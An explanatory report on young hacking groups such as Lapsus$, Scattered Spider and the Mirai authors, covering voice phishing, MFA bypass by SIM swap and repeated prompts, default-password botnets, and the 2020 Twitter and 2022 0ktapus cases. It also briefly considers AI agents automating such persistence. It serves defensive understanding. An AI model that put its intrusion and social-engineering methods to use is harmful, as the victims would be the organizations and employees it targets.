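# Teenage and amateur hacking groups that breached major organizations, and what they imply for AI agents

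## Who these groups are and how a break-in works without new exploits

Since 2016, teenagers and people barely out of their teens have broken into some of the world's largest and best-defended organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and London's public transport authority. They mostly used stolen or default passwords, phone calls to employees and repeated attempts, and rarely relied on newly discovered software flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, published its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* in 2023. Because a loosely organized group that included several juveniles had easily breached well-funded security programmes, the board asked how the same programmes would fare against a well-resourced crime syndicate or a foreign state.

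### The offenders

Many of these young people come from the Com (short for "the Community"), a loose, mostly English-language network of chat groups. The FBI (2025) estimates that thousands of people count themselves as current or recent members, typically between 11 and 25 years old. Britain's National Crime Agency describes the members of such networks as mostly teenage boys. Members find recruits on gaming sites and social media. The FBI ties the Com to hacking, hoax emergency calls, real-world violence and the extortion of children, and members often take part in more than one of these.

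In *The Dark Nexus Between Harm Groups and ‘The Com’*, the security journalist Brian Krebs (2024) likened the Com to a social network for criminals, spread over many Telegram and Discord servers, where members can team up instantly and boast about what they have stolen. Group names are therefore less precise than they look in headlines. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil. "Scattered Spider" is the security firm CrowdStrike's label for hackers from several different cliques. Krebs reported that a British 17-year-old arrested over the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts had belonged to Lapsus$ at 15.

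Members' motives include money, notoriety and amusement, and researchers disagree about the mix. In an alert on the Com's hacking wing, the FBI calls cryptocurrency theft the main motive for many members. It adds that standing in these groups depends on skill and account balances, so money and status are hard to separate. Lapsus$ said it wanted only profit, yet it rarely followed up on its ransom demands. The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) attributes the vast majority of attacks on the UK to criminals abroad seeking money, and a small number to UK residents whose motives included notoriety.

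"Amateur" here means young and outside any state or established criminal organization, but not necessarily unskilled. The FBI describes the hacking wing as "technically sophisticated" and says some members have links to ransomware businesses, which rent out malware that locks a victim's files. These hackers can also work directly with organized criminals. Krebs wrote that the MGM attack was the first known partnership between young American and British hackers and a Russian ransomware gang.

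### An intrusion in five stages

An exploit is a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The most prized exploits rely on a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, for which no fix exists yet. Researchers saw no zero-days in the attacks that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied. A few of the attackers got in through known flaws, but fixes were available for all of them and the victims had not installed them. To see how the other attacks worked, we can compare what an exploit would do at each stage of a break-in with what these groups did.

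A break-in starts with research. An attacker who plans to use an exploit studies which machines face the internet, what software they run and where that software might fail. The young groups did some standard scanning too, but they also studied people. They collected employees' photographs, the structure of departments, the routines of the help desk and the names of suppliers. A joint US government alert from August 2020, which Krebs on Security (2022) quotes, describes callers who compiled dossiers from social media, recruiting tools and background-check services. Some attackers also sent phone and internet companies forged police requests for customer data. US law lets companies answer police requests immediately when a life is in danger, and the forgers relied on companies responding quickly.

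Next the attacker needs a way in. The young groups logged in with credentials instead of using an exploit to make an internet-facing server run their commands without a login. Credentials are the usernames, passwords, keys or session tokens that prove a user's identity to a system. (A session token is the digital pass a website issues after a login so that the user need not log in again on every page.) Attackers can buy credentials collected by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from infected computers, usually for resale. They can also buy ready-made entry to company networks from criminals called initial access brokers. The median time between a first entry and its hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual review of break-ins by Google's incident-response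 firm Mandiant.

Where buying did not work, the groups turned to social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access. They sent employees to imitation login pages. They also used voice phishing, in which a caller gets a password or a reset by posing as the IT help desk to an employee, or as an employee to the help desk. Lapsus$ advertised for insiders and offered staff at phone companies as much as $20,000 a week. Outsourcing firms made good targets because one contractor's account could give access to several clients' systems, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that companies did not always include those firms in their security planning.

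A password alone may not be enough, since many companies require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof besides the password. An exploit that gives direct control of a server can bypass this check along with the rest of the login. Without one, the attacker has to obtain the second proof from somebody, and the difficulty depends on the kind of MFA. The Cyber Safety Review Board grades the kinds in line with US and European agencies, here from weakest to strongest:

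| Second proof | How attackers get past it |
|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or phone call | SIM swap, or a fake login page that collects the code |
| Prompt in a phone app that the user taps to approve | Repeated prompts until the user gives in |
| Code from an app, or a number the user must match | Fake login page or caller that obtains the code |
| Phishing-resistant authentication, usually a hardware security key | A fake page captures nothing usable, because cryptography ties the login to the real website |

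A SIM swap moves a victim's phone number to the attacker's SIM card, so that calls and texted codes go to the attacker. Phone companies make the same transfer legitimately whenever a customer changes phones. Lapsus$ took over the accounts of phone-company employees and contractors and made the switch with the companies' own customer-management tools. When logins required approval in an app, attackers sent one request after another, sometimes late at night, or posed as the help desk in a chat message and told the employee to approve. A caller can get around even a hardware key by persuading the help desk to enrol a new device.

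An ordinary employee's account rarely reaches what the intruder wants, so the fourth stage is to gain wider rights. An expert might exploit a flaw in the operating system to turn a normal user into an administrator, but these groups often searched for passwords that somebody had stored carelessly. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, cloud keys in a workplace chat, and a powerful login written into a script on a badly protected shared drive. Using real credentials also looked like normal work in the logs. The groups did use exploits at this stage, though not new ones. One security company estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of Lapsus$'s break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who may do what on a corporate network.

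The last stage is theft or disruption, where experts differ from the young groups mainly in their patience. Spies try to keep their access. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days before anyone detected an espionage case, and describes custom malware that survived for nearly 400 days on network equipment that security software does not monitor. Lapsus$ took what it could reach before the real employee noticed. An executive at one of its targets told Krebs on Security that companies had not prepared for an intruder who asks, "What can these 2-3 accounts get me in the next 6 hours?" Data extortion often followed, in which the thieves demanded payment not to publish what they had taken, whether or not they had also locked the victim's systems. According to the National Crime Agency, British and American offenders who used ransomware relied on strains that other criminals had developed. A DDoS attack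 knocks a service offline without entering the target's systems, by flooding it with traffic from many devices. These usually belong to a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices under common control.

### Persistence and numbers

In security, "persistence" means keeping access after a break-in, for instance by adding an extra administrator account. For these groups, the everyday sense of continuing to try after failures matters more. "These guys were not leet, just damn persistent," the same executive told Krebs on Security, using hacker slang for "elite." Amit Yoran, then head of the security company Tenable, told a congressional committee that Lapsus$ had shown what a group of teenagers could do with only $25,000. His company sells security products, so he had reason to stress the danger, but the low figure is consistent with the group's methods.

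Repeated calls can work even when each one is unlikely to succeed. If each call to an employee has a 2 per cent chance of success and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* calls succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18 per cent after ten calls and 87 per cent after a hundred. Real calls are not independent. Callers learned a company's jargon and hierarchy from failed calls, as Krebs on Security had observed of earlier voice phishers in 2020, so their later calls sounded more convincing. But an employee who reports a strange call can put colleagues on guard.

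Attackers still use exploits. Among all attackers, exploited flaws recently overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual breach report, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Security Point Break (2026) gives the shares as 31 per cent for exploited flaws and 13 per cent for credential abuse, though part of the drop in credential abuse came from a change in how Verizon classifies cases. Kutscher reports that exploits accounted for 32 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, followed by voice phishing at 11 per cent. These counts include old flaws that victims had failed to fix, so they do not measure how often attackers needed a zero-day.

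The order reverses for cloud services, where an outside provider holds a company's data and employees reach it through a login page. SecurityWeek reports from the same Mandiant investigations that voice phishing accounted for 23 per cent of cloud intrusions and exploits for 6 per cent, largely because of Scattered Spider and another group, ShinyHunters. So the young groups' methods account for a minority of break-ins overall, but they work especially well against cloud services, where many large companies now keep their data.

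An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little human direction. A person sets the goal, and the system chooses an action, looks at the result and decides what to try next, much like an intruder who keeps trying. Running more copies of a program also costs less than adding accomplices. The cases therefore bear on whether persistence and numbers replaced expertise, and whether software could supply them. The National Crime Agency already finds that AI tools lower the barrier for people with little technical knowledge. It also says English-speaking offenders benefit from their native language and their understanding of their victims, an advantage that persistence alone does not provide. For 2025, Kutscher still traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organizational failures and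 did not regard AI as the direct cause of that year's breaches.

### The cases

The legal status of these cases varies. Two men pleaded guilty in June 2026 to the 2024 attack on Transport for London (Krebs, *Scattered Spider*), and *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported their prison sentences in July. British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July 2025 over the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*), but an arrest is not a conviction. The campaign against users of Salesforce, a customer-records service, began in May 2025. Krebs (2025, *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’*) attributed it to an apparent merger of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters.

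| Date | Target or campaign | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Mirai botnet | DDoS attacks |
| July 2020 | Twitter | Account takeover for a cryptocurrency scam |
| Late 2021 to 2022 | Lapsus$ against Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta, Samsung and others | Data extortion |
| Summer 2022 | Twilio, Cloudflare and others | Text-message phishing for credentials |
| September 2023 | MGM Resorts | Ransomware |
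| 2024 | Customers of Snowflake, a cloud data provider | Data theft |
| August 2024 | Transport for London | Network intrusion and disruption |
| 2025 | Marks & Spencer, Co-op, Harrods | Data theft and extortion |
| From May 2025 | Customers of Salesforce | Data extortion |
| 2025 to 2026 | Various organizations | Intrusions in which AI supplied skill or labour |

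## Mirai, 2016: a botnet built from factory passwords

Mirai is malware that takes over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers and uses them for DDoS attacks. Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, all about 19 or 20, built it in the summer of 2016. Within two months their botnet had launched some of the largest DDoS attacks then on record. The original version got into devices only by trying factory-set passwords, which worked when owners had never changed them. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracked Mirai's spread for seven months and concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could capture enough low-end devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

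### Game servers and the business of attacking them

PBS's *Massive 2016 Botnet Attack Traced to Video Game Grudges* reports that the three wanted an advantage in the business of hosting Minecraft, a video game that people play together on privately run servers. The owner of a large server could earn more than $50,000 a month, according to Krebs on Security (2017). Players whose server went offline moved to another one, sometimes for good, so a DDoS attack could drive away a competitor's customers. The attacks also created demand for DDoS protection, which Jha and White sold through their company, ProTraf Solutions. An executive at a competitor, ProxyPipe, accused the people at ProTraf of repeatedly knocking his company offline in 2015, after which many of its customers switched to ProTraf. The guilty pleas of 2017 did not cover that accusation.

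By the time the FBI first questioned White and Jha, the group was also renting out parts of the Mirai botnet to other criminals, as Krebs on Security (2018) reported.

Jha also had a target of his own, Rutgers University in New Jersey, where he was studying computer science. He attacked its network repeatedly between November 2014 and September 2016. His attacks sometimes kept the portal where students handed in their work offline for several days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. The first attack came almost two years before Mirai existed, so he already had other means of launching attacks.

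Attackers were already using factory passwords before Mirai. An older family of malware, known as Bashlite or Qbot, had captured devices with six common usernames and 14 common passwords. White told Krebs on Security that he had written parts of it, including the code that spread it from device to device. In July 2015 another young man in the DDoS-protection business boasted to Krebs that he had scanned the internet with a few default logins and installed a program on 250,000 devices.

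### How the botnet spread

Once Mirai was running, it spread without anyone directing it. An infected device contacted internet addresses at random, looking for machines that accepted remote logins through an old and poorly protected service. When a machine answered, the device tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, drawn at random from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the device sent the address and the credentials to a central server. A separate program then logged in, identified the machine's hardware and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The newly infected device began its own search while it waited for orders to attack.

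Most of the individual attempts failed. If a camera accepts exactly one of the 62 pairs, a visit from an infected device that tries ten different pairs at random has a 10/62, or about 16 per cent, chance of success. But other infected devices keep arriving with fresh random guesses. As with repeated phone calls, the chance that at least one of *n* visits succeeds is 1 − (52/62)ⁿ, which is about 50 per cent after four visits, 83 per cent after ten and 97 per cent after twenty. Failed logins on a camera also alert no one, whereas an employee might report a suspicious call.

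Each device contributed very little. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most of them scanned at less than 250 bytes per second, roughly 6,000 times slower than SQL Slammer, an earlier worm (malware that spreads by itself). Mirai deleted its own file to avoid discovery, so restarting a device removed the infection. However, a restart did not change the password, so another infected device could find the machine and take it over again. Losing any one camera therefore mattered little as long as the search continued.

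The researchers measured the botnet's growth with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. Mirai's scanning messages were easy to pick out because they had a peculiarity that almost never occurs by chance. The botnet appeared in the early hours of 1 August 2016, and 834 devices were scanning within a minute. It had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The researchers estimated that it initially doubled in size about every 76 minutes.

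Mirai's growth slowed during its first day. At one doubling every 76 minutes, the botnet would have needed about 6.3 doublings, or eight hours, to grow from 834 devices to 64,500, but it took 20 hours. Twenty hours at that rate would have allowed almost 16 doublings, enough for about 47 million devices. The botnet grew much faster than that in its opening minutes, when it expanded thirteenfold in nine minutes. A single server had scanned the internet for about two hours earlier that morning, so Mirai's creators may have started with a stock of devices whose passwords they already knew.

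Growth of this kind has to slow down, because each newly infected device joins the search for targets but leaves one fewer to find. In September the botnet levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. Jha's plea agreement gives a similar figure, more than 300,000, according to Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet*. The often-quoted peak of 600,000 came at the end of November, after other people had got the code and added an exploit to it.

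Earlier worms had spread faster by exploiting software flaws. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes in its early phase and Blaster every nine. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for Mirai's slower start, including weak hardware, the low success rate of password guessing and a bottleneck in the program that installed the malware. Mirai still grew to about the same size as some of the largest earlier botnets using only a list of passwords.

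Owners of infected devices could do little about the infections because many of the devices had no screen or keyboard, few received automatic updates, and manufacturers had no way to contact buyers. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for about 41 per cent of infections on the day of the attack on Krebs on Security. The researchers attributed the mix of infected devices largely to the market shares and design decisions of a few manufacturers. A different random password on each device would have defeated the original version of Mirai.

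### The attacks by the original botnet

The first well-known target was OVH, a large French hosting company, which came under attack from 18 September. According to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, OVH reported a peak of about 1 terabit per second (Tbps) from 145,000 devices. That is roughly 7 megabits per second per device, which an ordinary home connection can supply. OVH did not take part in the measurement study, and its figure is well above anything the researchers saw in other Mirai attacks. The company's founder said the attackers were targeting Minecraft servers it hosted.

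On 21 September the botnet hit Krebs's site, Krebs on Security, with 623 gigabits per second of traffic. The site had recorded 269 DDoS attacks since July 2012, and this one was 35 times larger than the average. Akamai, which had been protecting the site, withdrew its support, and the site stayed offline for almost four days until it moved to a Google service. The researchers compared 12,847 attacking addresses with the devices they had seen scanning, and 96 per cent matched.

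Jha told a friend at the time that a customer had paid for the attack on Krebs and had rented tens of thousands of infected devices for it. If he was telling the truth, someone who may have had no part in building the botnet was able to take a professionally defended site offline for days just by paying.

### What others did once they had the code

On 30 September 2016 Jha published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum under the name Anna-Senpai. The FBI had already questioned him and White, and according to Krebs on Security, Mirai's creators hoped to distance themselves from the botnet. Their involvement in the original Mirai ended that autumn. Dozens of copies soon appeared. Between 27 September and the end of February 2017, the researchers counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims and found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. The operators also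 used Mirai against one another, attacking about one in ten of the control servers.

The best-known attack came from one of these copies, which struck Dyn on 21 October. Dyn helped run the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers need. For several hours, people could reach Twitter, Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and other sites only now and then, or not at all. Dyn gave the researchers a list of about 107,000 addresses that had attacked it. Of these, 71 per cent matched known Mirai devices, so other machines may have joined in.

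The operators were probably aiming at gaming services rather than those websites. They sent 23 attack commands against Dyn's systems that day, along with others against Xbox Live and other gaming services, and the Dyn addresses they chose all handled Sony's PlayStation domain names. In 2020, a person who had been a juvenile in 2016 pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a variant of Mirai, and court documents described its target that day as the PlayStation Network, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. The court withheld the person's name. Sony estimated its lost net revenue at about $2.7 million. Jha, White and Norman did not plead guilty to the Dyn attack, and The Open University notes that there was no convincing evidence against them.

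Daniel Kaye, a 29-year-old British man, used the code to carry out attacks for hire. He confessed in a German court that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors. One competitor, Lonestar Cell, suffered 616 attacks, more than any other victim in the study. Kaye's version also contained an exploit for home routers, and in November 2016 he accidentally knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline while trying to take control of them unnoticed. Deutsche Telekom could repair them quickly because, unlike most of the devices that Mirai infected, they had an automatic update system. The German court gave Kaye a suspended prison sentence of a year and a half.

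### The skill it took to write and to copy

Mirai was persistent because software made the login attempts. Its creators did not have to sit through millions of failed logins the way a voice phisher has to sit through failed calls, and the program tried the last address the same way it tried the first.

Mirai's method of entry was crude, but the people who automated it were capable programmers. Jha, who admitted to writing the code and setting up the control servers, had taught himself to program from the age of about 12. In a forum post before the release, Anna-Senpai claimed eight years of programming experience. Mirai could scan much faster than Bashlite and ran on many kinds of hardware. It also removed competing malware from the devices it infected and closed the entry point it had used. According to the Justice Department, the three also looked for known and undisclosed software flaws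 that would give them control of more devices.

Those who came after them did not necessarily have to improve the program to build a large botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated each botnet's size from how often its devices looked up the address of a control server through one large American internet provider. By this rough measure, the botnet that attacked Dyn was the largest of all, slightly ahead of the original, yet the samples the researchers collected from it showed no sign of further development. Another group kept adding passwords to its copy, and its botnet ranked only 19th out of 33.

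Copying the code did not guarantee a large botnet. Bursztein, who co-wrote the study, points out that very few variants grew big enough to take down major websites. Many operators were competing for the same devices, and a device infected by one was unavailable to the others. To infect devices that the password list could not open, an operator also needed a new way in, such as Kaye's router exploit. That still took technical knowledge, even though the rest of the program was already written.

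### Pleas, probation and work for the FBI

Krebs on Security named Jha and White as Mirai's likely authors in January 2017. From December 2016 to February 2017, the group used another botnet, of more than 100,000 devices, mainly for advertising fraud, in which hijacked devices imitate people clicking on advertisements. The scheme earned about $180,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Mirai Authors Avoid Prison After Working With FBI* (2018).

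All three pleaded guilty in Alaska on 8 December 2017 to conspiracy over Mirai, and Jha and Norman also pleaded guilty over the advertising-fraud botnet. Five days later Jha pleaded guilty in New Jersey to the attacks on Rutgers, for which he faced a separate sentence. The Mirai case was in Alaska because the lead FBI agent worked there and had found infected video recorders in the state.

In September 2018 the Alaska court sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, with no prison time, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for leniency, citing the defendants' "extraordinary cooperation" in helping the FBI identify other offenders and stop large attacks on several companies. Jha alone had spent hundreds of hours on this work. The sentence required all three to keep helping the FBI.

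### The code's descendants, 2017 to 2026

Mirai's code remained in use after the convictions. Satori, a botnet that began with that published code, captured about 100,000 devices through flaws in routers, cameras and video recorders. Its developers kept adding exploits, and its successors infected up to 700,000 systems, according to Krebs on Security's *‘Satori’ IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (2019). Kenneth Schuchman, who was 21, pleaded guilty in 2019 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. In June 2020 a US court sentenced a defendant in the conspiracy to drug treatment and 18 months of community confinement, and prosecutors charged two more men, one from Canada and one from Northern Ireland. Attackers continued to exploit weak passwords, including in a 2026 campaign against company firewalls, but Satori's developers also had to find flaws.

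DDoS attacks have grown much larger since then. In the third quarter of 2025, a botnet called Aisuru had an estimated one to four million infected machines, according to Yoachimik and Pacheco in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*. It produced an attack of 29.7 Tbps, and had also attacked Krebs's site earlier that year, as heise online's *New DDoS peak value* reported. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* then recorded an attack of 31.4 Tbps, about 50 times the size of the one that took Krebs's site offline in 2016. Cloudflare sells DDoS protection and counts the attacks its own network blocks.

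On 19 March 2026 American authorities seized infrastructure belonging to Aisuru and three other botnets, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the four had infected more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026) and launched more than 300,000 attacks (CyberScoop, *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*). Their operators sold access to the devices, much as Mirai's authors had. Canadian and German authorities acted at the same time against people who ran the botnets. The U.S. Department of Justice office in Alaska that had prosecuted Jha, White and Norman announced the operation in *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*.

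The evidence that these four botnets descend from Mirai is weaker than for Satori, for which a plea agreement describes the operators' methods. Particle.news' *U.S., Canada and Germany Disrupt Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad Botnets*, a news aggregator's summary, calls all four Mirai-derived. It also reports that Kimwolf spread differently, reaching devices inside home networks through compromised Android TV boxes and services that route other people's traffic over household connections.

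The effect of the seizures is hard to judge. Attacks above 1 Tbps fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third, and The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) calls the March operation the likely reason. But Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 such attacks in the first half of the year, which means the number rose sixfold from 130 in the first quarter, just after the seizures, and fell months later. A separate operation in 21 countries, aimed at more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services, led to four arrests in the first half of the year and may also have had some effect.

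Smaller attacks became more common in the meantime. In the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million attacks on the network layer, where the attacker floods the connection itself, about three times as many as a year earlier. Traffic that it classifies as Mirai, whose code Jha had published ten years before, made up 46.5 per cent of the network-layer data it blocked that quarter. Cloudflare also named two recent botnets, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, among the new variants of such malware.

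## Twitter, Twilio and Cloudflare: trying employees until one gives way

The young hackers who broke into Twitter in July 2020 got in through its employees, rather than through devices as Mirai did. Many of the employees raised the alarm, but the hackers still took over famous accounts within about a day. Two years later, another group sent phishing text messages to employees of more than a hundred organizations. Twilio and Cloudflare, two of the targets, published detailed accounts, from which we can roughly estimate how often such messages work and learn what can make them fail.

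### Twitter, July 2020

On the afternoon of 14 July 2020, one or more callers began phoning Twitter employees, claiming to be from the company's IT help desk and following up on a VPN problem. The VPN (virtual private network) was the encrypted connection that staff used to reach Twitter's systems from home. VPN trouble had been common since Twitter moved to remote work in March because of the pandemic, according to Dark Reading's *Twitter Hack Analysis Drives Calls for Greater Security Regulation* (2020). The callers then sent employees to a fake VPN login page.

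The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated these events because the hackers had hijacked accounts belonging to cryptocurrency companies it regulates. Four employees gave up their credentials, according to Cooley's (2020) summary of the findings, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*. Twitter used MFA, but when the hackers entered the stolen passwords on the real login page, the employees received requests for a second proof of identity, and some responded to them.

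*Wired*, quoted in Krebs on Security (2022), put the number of employees who gave in at "maybe four, maybe six, maybe eight". It reported that many others had passed the messages on to the security team and gone back to work. Twitter, however, said the callers had targeted only a small number of employees. Neither account gives the number of calls, so we cannot work out a success rate.

Some of the employees who gave in had no permission to manage users' accounts. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that the hackers used these employees' credentials to get into the company's internal systems and learn how its processes worked. They then targeted colleagues who had access to the account-support tools, which could reset a user's password and MFA settings. Twitter described access to these tools as strictly limited, but more than 1,000 employees had it. ITPro's *More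 than 1,000 Twitter employees had the security access needed to aid* (2020) reports that Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, told investors that Twitter "fell behind" in restricting its internal tools and in protecting employees against social engineering.

The hackers first took over accounts with desirable usernames and sold access to them. On 15 July they took over the accounts of celebrities, politicians and companies, including Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and Apple, and posted a promise to double any bitcoin that readers sent. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of up to 36 and downloaded the data of seven. The bitcoin account received more than 400 transfers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack* (2020), and the New York regulator put the total at just over $118,000. Coinbase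 and three other cryptocurrency companies blocked their customers from sending the hackers more.

The regulator blamed much of the hackers' success on Twitter's weak controls. According to ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack* (2020), the company had gone seven months without a chief information security officer and had added no significant safeguards when its staff began working from home. The regulator also criticized Twitter's security monitoring and access controls. It judged Twitter by its cybersecurity rules for financial institutions, which did not bind the company. It called the break-in "jarringly easy" and proposed a dedicated regulator for the largest social media companies. Because it was arguing for new regulation, it had a reason to stress how easy the attack was, but Dorsey's admission supports its criticism of the internal tools.

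Graham Ivan Clark, who was 17 when police arrested him in Florida, admitted to orchestrating the scheme. He received three years in a juvenile facility under a plea deal, according to Lyngaas's *Twitter hacker pleads guilty, sentenced to 3 years* (2021). Joseph O'Connor, a British customer, discussed buying access to various Twitter accounts and agreed to pay $10,000 for one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses* (2023). He pleaded guilty in 2023, and his five-year sentence also covered stalking, extortion and the theft of about $794,000 in cryptocurrency through SIM swaps. In November 2025 the High Court in London ordered the seizure of his cryptocurrency holdings in a case concerning more than £4 million, according to Burges Salmon's *A new era for UK law enforcement*.

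### The text messages of 2022

The group behind the 2022 campaign texted employees, which let it reach many at once instead of calling them one at a time. The texts linked to copies of their companies' login pages. Many of the companies bought their login service from Okta, so the security company Group-IB named the campaign 0ktapus.

Group-IB's *0ktapus campaign* (2022) traced the activity back to at least March of that year and found 169 fake domains. The attackers had collected 9,931 sets of credentials, and 5,441 of the records included an MFA code. Group-IB could identify 136 of the organizations, 114 of them in the United States. These totals count what employees typed into fake pages, not successful break-ins. For example, Group-IB lists Cloudflare among the victims, although the attackers never got into its systems.

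Roberto Martinez, an analyst at Group-IB, thought the campaign's success was more likely due to careful planning than to luck. His colleague Rustam Mirkasymov said the methods were ordinary but pointed to how the attackers moved from one company to another. They started with phone companies and may have got employees' numbers there. Group-IB gave the police its findings about a suspect, and the later prosecutions of people linked to the campaign are part of the history of Scattered Spider.

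Twilio was a useful target because it sends text messages for other businesses, including login codes for some of Okta's customers. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), an employee gave credentials to a caller on 29 June. The intruder saw contact details for a few customers, and Twilio ended the access within 12 hours. In mid-July, attackers who were probably the same people sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees. The texts appeared to come from the IT department and typically said that a password had expired or a schedule had changed. Some employees entered their credentials on a fake login page, and the attackers used them to reach Twilio's internal administrative tools.

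Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August and last saw unauthorized activity on 9 August. The attackers accessed the data of 209 of its more than 270,000 customers. They also registered their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for generating login codes. As a precaution, Okta switched its text messages from Twilio to another provider (Okta, *Detecting Scatter Swine*, 2022).

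On 20 July, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, which sells internet security and other network services, received similar texts on their work and personal phones in less than a minute. Some employees' relatives received them too. The attackers had registered the fake site's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. Three employees typed their passwords on the fake site (Cloudflare, 2022).

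The fake page immediately sent each password to the attackers through the messaging service Telegram. It also asked for a login code, which the attackers could have used on the real page before it expired. But Cloudflare had given every employee a hardware security key and required it, instead of a code, for every application. The attackers tried to log in with the correct passwords but failed because they did not have the keys.

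Other differences between the companies may also have mattered. Twilio faced an attack that lasted weeks, and it did not publish how many employees gave in. But Cloudflare's login records are direct evidence that the hardware keys mattered, because the attackers had already got past the password when the login failed. After the attack, Twilio gave all its employees hardware keys.

### The chance that at least one attempt works

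The calculations for phone calls and for Mirai used particular cases of a general formula. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1 per cent and 300 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Even if 99 employees in 100 would refuse, an attacker who can try 300 of them will probably get at least one password. The table gives the result for other values.

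| Chance of success per attempt | 50 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Training can reduce *p*, but a modest reduction does not help much when *n* is large. Halving *p* from 1 to 0.5 per cent only lowers the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts from 95 to 78 per cent. Lowering that chance to 26 per cent would require cutting *p* to 0.1 per cent.

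Cloudflare is a security company that trained its staff to report anything suspicious, yet 3 of the at least 76 employees who were texted typed in their passwords, or about 4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of getting at least one password after about 17 texts and a 95 per cent chance after 76. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 11 per cent. Even at 0.8 per cent, an attacker sending 76 texts would have a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one password.

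### When one attempt changes the next

The formula is exact only if every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before. Real attempts affect one another. If *p*₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, *p*₂ the chance that the second does after the first has failed, and so on, the chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

A single alert employee can lower the attacker's chance of success on every later attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and after 50 failures somebody warns the whole company, which cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts falls from 95 to 53 per cent.

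Cloudflare responded quickly. Employees began reporting the texts within about a minute. Two minutes later the security team confirmed that company devices could no longer open the fake site, and eight minutes after the first reports it warned all employees by chat and email. The site's hosting provider took it down 28 minutes later. The team worked around the clock and encouraged reports even though more than 90 per cent of them turned out to be harmless. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees who had typed in their passwords, because it wanted people to admit mistakes.

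But even that response came after the last text had gone out, so the warning could stop employees from opening a message but could not reduce the number who received one. Cloudflare did not publish when the three employees entered their passwords, so we cannot tell how many others the warning kept from doing the same. A caller who spends several minutes on each employee would have made only a few calls before the same warning went out, so the simple formula fits a burst of texts better than a series of calls.

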